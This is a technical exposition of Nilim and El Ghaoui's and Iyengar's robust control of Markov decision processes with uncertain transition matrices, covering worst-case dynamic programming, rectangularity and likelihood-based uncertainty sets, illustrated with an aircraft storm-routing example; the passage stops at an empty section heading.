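# Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 method for controlling Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices

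## The problem of planning with estimated transition probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker, called the controller, observes the state of a system and picks an action. The state and action determine a cost and the probability of each possible next state. When the controller knows those probabilities, a backward calculation called dynamic programming finds the choices with the lowest expected cost.

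In most applications the true transition probabilities are unknown, so an analyst estimates them from records and then plans as if the estimates were exact. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) proposed planning against the worst probabilities that are plausible given the records, and showed how to do so with little more computation than ordinary planning takes. Garud Iyengar independently developed much of the same theory.

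### Planning with known probabilities

Consider an aircraft flying straight toward a zone where a storm may block its way. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, study this situation with weather updates about every 15 minutes, and they summarize past weather by counts. Out of 100 updates that showed a storm, 80 had a storm again at the next update. Out of 100 that showed clear sky, 25 had a storm at the next one. Dividing by 100 gives a transition matrix, a table whose row for each state lists the probabilities of the next state:

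| | Storm next | Clear next |
|---|---|---|
| Storm now | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Clear now | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Their model also tracks the aircraft's position. A smaller version, with invented costs measured in extra minutes of flight, has all the parts of an MDP. The pilot decides at time 0 and again at time 1, and reaches the zone at time 2. A detour adds 20 minutes if the pilot takes it at time 0 or 30 minutes at time 1, and ends the problem. Flying straight on adds nothing at that step, but if there is a storm at time 2, the pilot has to turn late, which adds 60 minutes.

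A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and possibly at each time. The value function $v_t(i)$ is the expected cost still to come from state $i$ at time $t$, here under the best policy. Write $c_t(i,a)$ for the immediate cost of action $a$ and $P_t^a(i,j)$ for the probability that it leads from state $i$ to state $j$. The Bellman recursion starts from the known final costs and works backwards:

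$$v_t(i) = \min_a \Big( c_t(i,a) + \sum_j P_t^a(i,j)\, v_{t+1}(j) \Big).$$

At time 1, with a storm in view, flying on adds an expected 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes, so the pilot takes the 30-minute detour. Under a clear sky, it adds only an expected 0.25 × 60 = 15 minutes, so the pilot flies on. The calculation for time 0 uses these two values, 30 and 15. Under a clear sky at time 0, flying on adds an expected 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 15 = 18.75 minutes, while turning away at once adds 20, so the best policy is to fly on.

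Many problems have no natural last step. The usual device is a discount factor $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\nu^t$, so that the total stays finite. The value function then no longer depends on time and satisfies

$$v(i) = \min_a \Big( c(i,a) + \nu \sum_j P^a(i,j)\, v(j) \Big).$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves three standard facts for the equivalent problem of maximizing rewards. First, the equation has exactly one solution. Second, repeatedly applying its right-hand side converges to that solution, and each pass multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. Third, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. The calculation needs more passes when the discount factor is closer to 1.

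### What estimation error does to the plan

At time 0, flying on beats turning away by an expected 1.25 minutes. Suppose the true chance that a storm forms in clear sky is 0.30 rather than 0.25. The expected cost of flying on is then 18 minutes at time 1 and 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 18 = 21.6 minutes at time 0, so the pilot should have turned away at once. Turning away becomes the better choice at a rate between 27 and 28 storms per hundred clear updates. Even if the true rate were exactly 25%, a sample of 100 updates would show 28 or more storms by chance over a quarter of the time.

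In the toy case, a wrong decision this close to the break-even point loses only 1.6 minutes. But real problems have many states and steps, and the recursion passes each error back to every earlier decision. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the resulting loss by tracking how errors grow as the calculation steps backwards. Storm forecasts also left plenty of room for error. Nilim and colleagues report that the aviation forecast then in use had a false-alarm rate of 0.75 and caught 28% of storms, while the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 0.20 and at least 80% of storms caught.

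The size of the effect depends on how probabilities enter the value function. For a fixed policy with discount factor $\alpha$, transition matrix $P$ and expected one-step rewards $R$, the vector of values is

$$Y = (I - \alpha P)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Values are linear in the rewards, so unbiased noise in $R$ alone averages out. They are not linear in $P$. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, point out that errors in the estimated matrix therefore produce both bias and variance, and that the matrix inverse can turn a small error into a large one, especially when the discount factor is near 1.

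*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, an earlier conference paper by Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), measured the error in value estimates using the records of a mail-order firm with about 1.72 million customers. They sorted customers into 64 states by purchase history, split the data into segments and estimated the firm's future profit per customer from each segment separately. Even with about 1.5 million transactions per segment, which few planners have for 64 states, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5.1% of the profit. With 16 million, it was 2.9%. The bias was typically much smaller than the standard deviation, so correcting for it gains little.

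Those figures are for a fixed policy. Optimizing the policy makes the problem worse, because when cost estimates are noisy, the action with the lowest estimate tends to be one whose cost was underestimated.

### A game against nature

Nilim and El Ghaoui's remedy is to replace the single estimated matrix by an uncertainty set, a collection of transition probabilities from which an imagined opponent may pick. They call the opponent nature. The controller chooses a policy to make the expected cost small, and nature chooses the probabilities to make it large. For policy $\pi$ and a sequence of transition matrices $\tau$, let $C_N(\pi,\tau)$ be the expected total cost over $N$ steps. The robust problem is

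$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\tau} C_N(\pi,\tau).$$

In the storm example, suppose the chance that a storm forms in clear sky can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30. The worst case for flying on is 0.30, which raises the expected cost to 21.6 minutes. The cost of an immediate detour is 20 minutes whatever the chance of a storm, so the robust policy detours. If the estimate of 0.25 was right, the pilot loses 1.25 minutes on average by detouring.

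How often may nature choose? Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, their conference paper of 2003, define two versions of the game. Under stationary uncertainty nature picks the matrices once, after seeing the policy, and they stay fixed from then on. Under time-varying uncertainty it may pick afresh from the same set at every step. Iyengar calls these the static and dynamic models. Write $\mathcal{T}_s$ for the fixed choices and $\mathcal{T}$ for the time-varying ones. Every fixed choice is also a permitted time-varying choice, one that happens to repeat itself, so nature can do at least as much damage in the time-varying game:

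$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_s} C_N(\pi,\tau) \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} C_N(\pi,\tau).$$

The pilot's problem has the same worst-case value whether nature must keep one storm probability or may change it between steps, because a higher probability hurts at every step. The values differ under slightly different rules. Suppose the sky starts clear, the controller has no choices, and a storm at the first update cancels the trip with no time lost, while a storm at the second loses 100 minutes. The worst outcome is now clear weather followed by a storm. If nature must keep one probability, the worst case is 0.30, with an expected loss of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 minutes. If it may switch from 0.20 to 0.30, the expected loss rises to 100 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 minutes.

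Fixed transition probabilities are easier to estimate, because every past transition out of a state is evidence about the same row of the matrix, and standard methods turn the counts into a confidence region. But the 2003 paper says the game with fixed probabilities "seems to be hard to solve". A variant of the Bellman recursion solves the time-varying game, but if the matrix can change at every step, it is much less clear how to use counts of past transitions to predict the next one.

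Nilim and El Ghaoui build the uncertainty set as though the probabilities were fixed, from regions of high likelihood around the estimates, and then solve the time-varying game over that set. The game drops the assumption that justified the set, but the inequality makes this safe, because any cost a policy guarantees against an opponent who may switch is also guaranteed against one who may not. The drawback is extra caution, since the controller guards against switches that the statistical model has already ruled out. For discounted costs, the paper also states that the gap between the two values goes to zero as the horizon grows, and leaves the proof to a longer technical report.

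### What earlier methods offered

Worst-case planning for MDPs was about thirty years old by 2005. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), Satia and Lave formulated the problem as a game against an adversary and also in a Bayesian version, in which the planner starts from a prior probability distribution over the possible transition matrices. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

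Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that the Bayesian approach is hard to apply because it requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior. This objection is strongest when data are scarce, since the choice among reasonable priors matters much less with hundreds of observations per row of the transition matrix.

Most of the other work confined the matrix to a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each row by a finite number of such inequalities and thought this form well suited to both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. In a 1997 conference paper, Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean used a simpler polytope, with a lower and an upper bound for each probability. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), computes an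 interval for each state containing its value under all the permitted models, and offers the method for cases where no prior is available.

Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that general polytopes add a lot of computation, and that polytopes, especially interval matrices, can represent statistical uncertainty so poorly that the resulting policies are very conservative. The storm example cannot show the statistical problem because each of its rows has only one free number, which an interval describes well. With ten possible storms, the routing model has 2^10 = 1,024 weather states, and each row has 1,024 entries. Separate intervals allow hundreds of these entries to take their most unfavourable values together, as long as the row sums to one. Sampling error would hardly ever produce such a combination, and a region built from the joint likelihood of the whole row excludes most of them.

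Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, also criticizes the polytope papers for not discussing how to construct the polytope. He says that solving the resulting problem takes at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. He adds that Satia and Lave did not show that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges.

The closest predecessor is a 2001 Carnegie Mellon University report by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*. It showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It also showed that the problem becomes tractable when the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. Nilim and El Ghaoui accept the general result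 but object that the report gives no specific algorithm and states the key recursion without proof. By 2003, researchers had the game formulation and a reason to expect that some versions of it were solvable, but they lacked an uncertainty set that could be both derived directly from transition counts and optimized over with little computation.

### The two publications

It is hard to say whether Nilim and El Ghaoui or Iyengar has priority. Nilim and El Ghaoui issued a Berkeley technical report in 2002. Iyengar submitted his own report on 3 December 2002 and revised it in May 2004. He writes there that he learned of the Berkeley report while preparing his paper for publication. He credits it with first obtaining the computational results on confidence-region sets, but faults its theory for lacking a proof that the recursion gives the value of the game. Nilim and El Ghaoui's short paper for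 the 2003 NIPS machine-learning conference states the theorems and refers to a further report, from January 2004, for the proofs.

Iyengar published first, in the May 2005 issue of *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and in the abstract again credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the techniques for constructing suitable sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui's article appeared in *Operations Research* that September.

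In the abstract of their 2005 article, Nilim and El Ghaoui allow uncertainty sets that need not be convex. They state that the game has the same value whether the controller or nature commits first, a property they call perfect duality, and that a "robust dynamic programming" recursion therefore solves it. They write that sets built from likelihood regions or entropy bounds represent uncertainty accurately in statistical terms and add robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". They report similar results for other sets, including a finite list of candidate matrices.

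The last claim is that, in a path-planning example, the robust strategy gives a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one, even if the planner has only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. A policy chosen to minimize the worst case can hardly do worse on that measure when the uncertainty set is right, so the claim is interesting mainly for the size of the gain and how much of it remains when the guess is bad.

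## Computing a policy against the worst case, and Iyengar's parallel proof

### The robust recursion

To solve the time-varying game, Nilim and El Ghaoui change one term of the Bellman recursion. Ordinary planning works out the expected cost still to come from the estimated row of the transition matrix. Robust dynamic programming uses the largest expected cost that any permitted row can produce. Write $\mathcal{P}_i^a$ for the set of permitted rows for state $i$ and action $a$, and

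$$\sigma_{\mathcal{P}}(v) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_j p(j)\, v(j).$$

Finding this maximum is the inner problem. The recursion in the 2003 conference paper starts from the final costs, $v_N = c_N$, and runs backwards:

$$v_t(i) = \min_a \Big( c_t(i,a) + \sigma_{\mathcal{P}_i^a}(v_{t+1}) \Big).$$

The robust policy takes the action that attains the minimum. In the storm example, the recursion gives 0.30 as the worst-case chance of a storm at both steps. This produces the 21.6 minutes for flying on, so the policy is to detour.

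The worst row depends on $v_{t+1}$, so the planner has to find it again at every step. If the recursion uses a given policy's actions instead of minimizing over actions, it computes that policy's worst-case cost. An operator can use this to evaluate an existing policy before deciding whether to replace it.

### Why the order of play does not matter

By the perfect duality that Nilim and El Ghaoui state, nature gains nothing from seeing the policy before it chooses its rows:

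$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} C_N(\pi,\tau) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \min_{\pi} C_N(\pi,\tau),$$

and both sides equal $v_0(i_0)$, where $i_0$ is the starting state. A short argument proves this if each row set contains its worst row.

Let $v$ be the solution of the recursion, and suppose that for every state, action and time, nature fixes a row that attains the maximum in $\sigma(v_{t+1})$. The controller then faces an ordinary MDP. Because the fixed rows attain the maxima in the robust recursion, $v$ also satisfies this MDP's Bellman recursion and is therefore its optimal value. No policy can bring the expected cost below $v_0(i_0)$ against these rows, so nature can guarantee at least that cost even if it chooses its rows before the controller chooses a policy.

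Now suppose the controller commits first, to the robust policy. At the last step, the expected cost is at most $v_{N-1}(i)$ whichever row nature uses, because $\sigma$ is the maximum over all of them. By backward induction, the corresponding bound holds at every earlier step, so the controller's total expected cost is at most $v_0(i_0)$. Moving first never helps either side, so the two orders of play have the same value.

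Minimax theorems usually need convex sets, but this one does not. Grand-Clément, who proves the discounted version in the same way, admits that the proof may look like magic. He explains that nature does not need to adapt to the policy because it can choose a worst row for every action in advance, including actions the controller never takes. The argument never mixes two rows, so it works for a finite list of candidate rows as well as for a convex region. Nilim and El Ghaoui also conclude that the result is the same if the players alternate, each committing to one step at a time.

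The proof does rely on one thing, which is that nature can put all its worst rows together into a single permitted choice.

### Discounted costs

With a discount factor $\nu$ and no final step, the value function solves

$$v(i) = \min_a \Big( c(i,a) + \nu\, \sigma_{\mathcal{P}_i^a}(v) \Big).$$

Repeated passes converge to the solution for the same reason as in ordinary planning. If two value functions $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, then their expected values differ by at most $d$ under any row, and so do their maximum expected values over rows. Taking the minimum over actions cannot increase the difference either. Each pass therefore multiplies the error by at most $\nu$.

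Nilim and El Ghaoui stop when two successive passes, $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$, differ in every state by less than

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\varepsilon}{2\nu},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss the planner will accept. If the last change was $d$, all later changes together add at most $\nu d + \nu^2 d + \dots = \nu d/(1-\nu)$, which the rule keeps below $\varepsilon/2$. By the same sum, the policy that attains the minima in the last pass has a worst-case cost within $\varepsilon/2$ of $v_{k+1}$, and so within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For an accuracy of one minute, the threshold is about 0.056 minutes at $\nu = 0.9$ and 0.005 at $\nu = 0.99$.

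### What nature gains by switching

When the true probabilities are fixed, letting nature change them between steps can overstate the worst case by much more than in the cancelled-trip example, where it raised the loss from 21 minutes to 24. Suppose a system starts in state X. At each step from X, it moves to Y with probability $p$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise stays in X. From Y it moves to Z and remains there. The only cost is 1 for being in Y after exactly two steps, and the controller has no choices.

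The system incurs the cost only if it stays in X once and then moves. Working backwards, the recursion picks $p = 0.9$ for the second step, which gives X a value of 0.9 at time 1. For the first step it picks $p = 0.1$, to keep the system in X, so the robust value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If $p$ has to be the same at both steps, the expected cost is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The robust value is then more than three times the true worst case, even though the row set is exactly right.

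Discounting removes this problem over long horizons. The 2003 corollary showing that the gap vanishes applies to costs of the form $\nu^t c(i,a)$, where $c$ does not depend on time. Nilim and El Ghaoui state that the gap shrinks geometrically with the horizon $N$, at rate $\nu$, and is zero in the infinite-horizon problem.

This follows from the duality argument, because the discounted equation has a single $v$, so nature needs only one worst row for each state and action and can use it forever. Switching rows over time would not let nature raise the cost. Cutting the problem off after $N$ steps drops costs of at most $\nu^N c_{\max}/(1-\nu)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest one-step cost, so the finite-horizon gap is at most that amount. At $\nu = 0.9$, the bound is about 3.5 times $c_{\max}$ for ten steps, which is too loose to be useful, and about 0.05 times $c_{\max}$ for fifty.

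The corollary does not cover the example, where the cost falls only at one date. If Y had the same cost at every date, subject to discounting, nature would do the most harm by reaching it as soon as possible. It would therefore choose $p = 0.9$ every time, and there would be no gap at any horizon. Problems with deadlines, or with costs that fall only at the end, have no such guarantee.

### Iyengar's version

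Iyengar maximizes rewards, so his inner problem is a minimization:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') \big[ r_t(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s') \big].$$

Iyengar's setting is broader. The number of states may be countably infinite, in which case suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima, and the reward may depend on the next state. The 2003 paper considers only policies that choose an action from the current state and time, whereas Iyengar also lets the controller randomize and use the whole history of states and actions. He proves that neither randomizing nor using the history raises the worst-case reward.

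Iyengar's proof differs mainly in making explicit an assumption about what nature may do, which he calls rectangularity and takes from work by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Nature's choice of a row for one state, action and time must not restrict its choices for any other. Formally, the set of probability laws that a policy allows is a product of separate sets, one for each step. The proof uses this product to split nature's minimization into two parts. Nature can minimize the rewards after the next step separately for each state the system might reach, and then choose the row for the current step, which gives the recursion.

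For discounted problems he proves the same contraction property and adds a policy iteration method. He evaluates a policy by looking for the largest $V$ that satisfies

$$V(s) \le \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,s') + \lambda V(s')\big]$$

for every state $s$ and every permitted row $p$ under the policy's action, where $\lambda$ is his discount factor. This is a convex problem, but he expects it to be too expensive for most applications and suggests a few passes of the recursion instead. Ordinary MDPs can also be solved by linear programming. Iyengar found that the natural robust counterpart is not convex, so that route seems closed.

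Iyengar also gives an example where rectangularity fails. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. At time 1 the decision maker learns whether it is green, and at time 2 learns its colour. If $b$ is the probability of blue, the ball is not green with probability $1/3 + b$, and a ball that is not green is red with probability $(1/3)/(1/3 + b)$. The product of these probabilities is always 1/3, because 30 of the 90 balls are red.

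Rectangularity lets nature use one value of $b$ at time 1 and another at time 2. Suppose between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue, so that $b$ lies between 1/6 and 1/2. If $b$ is 1/6 in the first stage and 1/2 in the second, the chance of red is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5. If the values are swapped, it is 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9. The robust planner would therefore treat the chance of red, the one quantity known for certain, as anything from 20% to 56%.

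Iyengar thinks the assumption is often reasonable over a finite horizon, because the sources of ambiguity in different periods tend to be independent. He is more doubtful when the system keeps returning to the same state. Road traffic may well have changed by the time a driver comes back to a junction, but a data network works so fast that its delays may be the same on the next visit.

### What happens when rows are linked

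Besides the missing proof, Iyengar criticized the 2002 Berkeley report for assuming convex sets, which rules out a finite list of candidates, and for not discussing rectangularity. His revision of May 2004 cites only that report, although Nilim and El Ghaoui had dealt with much of this criticism by then. In their 2003 paper, they state duality as a theorem, with a reference to a proof, and drop the convexity assumption. They say only that the row sets contain probability distributions and that "no other property is assumed".

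Iyengar was right about the remaining point, rectangularity. In the 2003 paper, nature picks a whole matrix for each action from a given set, afresh at every step. Its choices are therefore independent across times and actions, but the definition doesn't make the rows of one matrix independent of each other, even though the recursion treats each row separately.

The recursion can overstate the worst-case cost when rows of the transition matrix share an uncertain parameter. In a small example, a machine goes to state A or state B with equal probability. It fails with probability $p$ from A and $1-p$ from B, where $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9 and has the same value in both rows. Failure costs 1, so the expected cost is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. The recursion uses $p = 0.9$ in A and $p = 0.1$ in B, and so computes a worst-case cost of 0.9, which no single $p$ can produce. If the controller could instead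 accept a certain cost of 0.6 at the start, the resulting policy would do so.

So the theorem, read literally, is false for this set. The cost that the recursion computes is still an upper bound, because independent rows give nature more options than linked ones. But the error matters in practice, since one of the 2003 paper's own models links the rows. It sets a single likelihood threshold for the whole matrix, so when one row is far from its estimate, the others can't differ as much from theirs.

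Grand-Clément shows how much independence the recursion needs for discounted problems with closed uncertainty sets. The recursion gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors exactly when the convex hull of the uncertainty set (the set with all mixtures added) is a product of separate row sets. Iyengar had written that the recursion works "if and only if" rectangularity holds, but he proved only the "if".

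Adding points from the convex hull of an uncertainty set can destroy its product structure without breaking the recursion. Suppose two uncertain probabilities can each be 0 or 1, so the possible pairs are the four corners of a square. Adding the centre destroys the product structure, because the set now contains (½, ½) but not (0, ½). The recursion still works because nature never does better at the centre than at the best corner.

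A weaker kind of independence is enough if the recursion also changes. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that only two kinds of set are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality: sets with independent rows, as in the two 2005 papers, and sets with independent states, which may link the rows for different actions in the same state. With the second kind, the controller may have to randomize. Some other linked sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state, which is how Nilim and El Ghaoui define costs. The machine example has costs of that kind, but the recursion still fails on it.

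The result that nature gains nothing by switching matrices in discounted problems also fails when rows are linked. Grand-Clément describes a system with two states that earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Nature can choose a matrix that sends both states to state 1, a matrix that sends both to state 2, or a mixture of the two. By alternating between the two matrices, nature can make the system change state at every step and keep the reward at zero, which no fixed mixture can do.

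### Can the controller gain by learning?

If the true probabilities never change, a controller who watches the system for long enough can learn them, and it seems this controller should do better than one who always takes the same action in the same state. Iyengar proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value in his static and dynamic models. He then remarks, without proof, that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary and that the best policies are "universal", a reference to Thomas Cover's investment rules that adapt to past returns.

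The remark is wrong about the worst-case value when the rows are independent. Nature's worst rows at the discounted solution are fixed, so a static adversary can use them. The controller then faces an ordinary MDP, in which no history-dependent policy beats the best stationary one. Learning the rows would not help, because the controller could do no better even if it knew them in advance. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy is optimal even among history-dependent policies, whether nature's rows are fixed or vary. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* for a controller with full memory and a static adversary.

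Learning does help when the rows are linked. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, with probability $p$, and the other leads there with probability $1-p$. Either way, the system then returns to the start. Nature fixes $p$ at 0 or 1. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and reaches the good state half the time. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees which action works and repeats it forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stationary policy earns about 2.4 and the policy with memory about 4.3.

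Here the controller learns about both actions from one observation. If nature could set the two rows separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and memory would not help. Memory would also not help if the rows stayed linked but nature could choose $p = 1/2$, since every policy would then reach the good state half the time. In Wang and colleagues' counterexamples, too, the recursion tends to fail when the controller can learn something about the adversary and use it.

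Iyengar's intuition also holds if the aim is something other than the worst case. Real transition probabilities are seldom the worst in the set, and a policy that adapts to them can do better than one that doesn't. Learning may also help over a finite horizon, where nature's worst rows may differ from step to step, as they did in the example with X, Y and Z. A static adversary cannot vary its rows in this way, so the duality argument then doesn't rule out a policy that learns and guarantees a lower cost than the recursion gives.

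## Building the uncertainty set and solving the inner problem

The size of the uncertainty set determines how cautious the robust policy is. Its shape determines how much computing the inner problem takes.

### Likelihood regions

Suppose the records contain $M$ transitions out of one state under one action, and a fraction $f_j$ of them led to state $j$. The log-likelihood of a candidate row $p$ is $M\sum_j f_j \log p_j$, which is highest at $p=f$. Any other row falls short of that maximum by $M\,D(f\|p)$, where

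$$D(f\|p)=\sum_j f_j\log\frac{f_j}{p_j}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. In their likelihood model, Nilim and El Ghaoui let nature use any row with $D(f\|p)\le\gamma$. Later work often calls this divergence the Burg entropy, as does *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs.

Nilim and El Ghaoui choose $\gamma$ using a standard large-sample result. If $p$ is the true row, $2M\,D(f\|p)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each probability that can vary freely. For a 95% confidence region for one row, $\gamma$ is therefore the 95% quantile of that distribution divided by $2M$.

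In the storm data, 80 of 100 storms persisted to the next update. Only one probability in this row is free, so the quantile is 3.84 and $\gamma$ is 0.0192. Solving

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{p}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{1-p}=0.0192$$

gives a range for storm persistence from about 0.715 to 0.870. The same calculation for the clear-sky row, with 25 storms in 100 updates, gives a range from 0.172 to 0.341. This is wider than the range of 0.20 to 0.30 assumed in the pilot's problem. At 0.341, flying on from a clear sky at time 0 has an expected cost of 23.7 minutes, so the robust pilot still takes the 20-minute detour.

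### One error budget for the whole matrix

Both Berkeley papers, however, apply their single threshold to the sum of all the rows' shortfalls. They then project the resulting region onto each row, keeping every value the row takes anywhere in the region. If all the other rows equal their estimates, their shortfalls are zero, so the remaining row's shortfall can be as large as the whole threshold.

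When both storm rows are free, there are two degrees of freedom, so the quantile rises to 5.99 and $\gamma$ to 0.0300. The projected range for storm persistence is about 0.691 to 0.885. The recursion lets both rows take their extreme values together, so it guards against every pair in a rectangle around the joint region. This rectangle contains the true pair about 97% of the time. A planner who wants 95% for the pair can get a narrower range, 0.702 to 0.879, by sizing each row separately at about 97.5%.

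The waste grows quickly with the number of rows. The routing model with ten storms has 1,024 states, so its transition matrix has over a million degrees of freedom if every entry is free. Projection then gives each row about 950 times the shortfall that a 95% region for that row alone would allow. Sizing the rows separately, so that all the regions contain their true rows at once 95% of the time, would require only about a tenth more shortfall per row than the 95% region for a single row.

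The constants are easy to get wrong. Wiesemann's lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, use the full quantile as the permitted shortfall instead of half of it, so a nominal 95% region for the two storm rows would cover 99.75%. Li, Kuhn and Sutter's *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) halves the quantile correctly but uses one row's degrees of freedom for a region over the whole matrix, which would cut the coverage to 85%. A planner can also avoid the formula and choose the radius by cross-validation, an option mentioned in *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022).

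### Priors, entropy bounds and transitions nobody has seen

A planner with prior information about a row can express it as a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_j-1}$. Multiplying this by the likelihood adds $\alpha_j-1$ to the count for state $j$, so the uncertainty set is a likelihood region with adjusted counts. The 2003 paper adds $\alpha-1$ to the frequencies, which makes sense only if $f$ stands for counts. With $\alpha_j=2$ for both states, the storm counts become 81 and 21, and the centre of the region moves from 0.80 to 0.794. Adding 1 to each frequency instead would move it to 0.60, giving the prior more weight than the hundred observations.

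Nilim and El Ghaoui's relative entropy model reverses the arguments of the divergence. Nature may use any row $p$ with $D(p\|q)\le\gamma$, where $q$ is a reference distribution such as the observed frequencies. Iyengar builds his main set the same way and sizes it with the same chi-squared quantile, which is valid because the two divergences are almost equal near the estimate. For the storm row, his set runs from 0.718 to 0.874, nearly the same as the likelihood region.

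The order matters much more when some count is zero. A transition with $f_j=0$ adds nothing to $D(f\|p)$, so a likelihood region lets nature give unseen transitions a total probability of up to $1-e^{-\gamma}$. If the records also had a column for severe storms, with none in 100 updates, the row would have two free probabilities, and nature could give a severe storm a chance of almost 3%. Under the entropy bound, nature can never use a transition with $q_j=0$, because any positive $p_j$ would make $D(p\|q)$ infinite.

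Under a likelihood region, nature can never set the probability of an observed transition to zero, but under an entropy bound it can if $\gamma$ is large enough. For example, $\gamma = 0.0101$ allows zero probability for an outcome seen once in 100 transitions.

Leaving out transitions that never appear in the data is right when physics or the rules of the system exclude them, but dangerous when the records are just too short to show them. The 2003 paper requires every entry of $q$ to be positive, so a planner whose data include zero counts has to smooth the frequencies first. Iyengar gives another way to choose $q$, which is to take the distribution closest to a prior guess among all those that match chosen sample averages.

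### Finding the worst row

For the likelihood region, the inner problem is to maximize $\sum_j p_j v_j$ subject to $\sum_j p_j=1$ and $D(f\|p)\le\gamma$. The row has $n$ entries, but Lagrange multipliers reduce the search to one number. Attach a multiplier $\mu$ to the first constraint and $\lambda$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_j$ to zero gives

$$p_j=\frac{\lambda f_j}{\mu-v_j},$$

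so nature scales up the probability of a next state more, the more costly that state is. Substituting this back leaves a function of the multipliers,

$$\mu-\lambda+\lambda\gamma+\lambda\sum_j f_j\log\frac{\lambda}{\mu-v_j},$$

whose minimum equals the worst-case cost, by convex duality. For a fixed $\mu$, the best $\lambda$ is $e^{-\gamma}\prod_j(\mu-v_j)^{f_j}$, and the remaining terms collapse to

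$$\sigma(v)=\min_{\mu\ge v_{\max}}\Big[\mu-e^{-\gamma}\prod_j(\mu-v_j)^{f_j}\Big],$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest cost in $v$.

The routing paper prints $\lambda = 1/\sum_j f_j/(\mu-v_j)$ at this point. This is the condition for the best $\mu$, and it agrees with the correct expression only at the optimum. The product form is the one to implement, because it guarantees the function in brackets is convex.

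A convex function of one variable is easy to minimize by bisection. At a trial $\mu$, the slope is one minus the sum of the candidate probabilities $p_j$. If they sum to more than one, $\mu$ is too small, and if they sum to less, it is too large. Either way, the search discards half the interval. Nilim and colleagues start between $v_{\max}$ and

$$\frac{v_{\max}-e^{-\gamma}\bar v}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

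where $\bar v=\sum_j f_jv_j$ is the expected cost under the estimate. If the costliest next state never occurred in the data, the minimum may lie at $\mu=v_{\max}$ itself, and the missing probability then goes to that state.

For the pilot who sees a storm at time 1 and considers flying on, the cost is 60 minutes if the storm persists and 0 otherwise, so the search for $\mu$ starts between 60 and 679. It ends near $\mu=149$, with a worst-case cost of 52.2 minutes, compared with 48 under the estimated probabilities. Eleven halvings are enough for an accuracy of a hundredth of a minute. Small regions start with longer intervals but need no more halvings than large ones, because the slope to the right of the minimum never exceeds $1-e^{-\gamma}$. Every trial value of the function is at least the true worst case, so stopping early never underestimates the worst-case cost.

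The entropy bound leads to a similar formula:

$$\max_{D(p\|q)\le\gamma}\sum_j p_jv_j=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[\lambda\gamma+\lambda\log\sum_j q_j e^{v_j/\lambda}\Big].$$

Here the worst row is proportional to $q_je^{v_j/\lambda}$. For the same pilot, the minimum is at $\lambda \approx 109$ and gives 52.5 minutes. Iyengar derives the version for rewards, also solves it by bisection, and calls his analysis essentially equivalent to Nilim and El Ghaoui's.

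### What the computation costs

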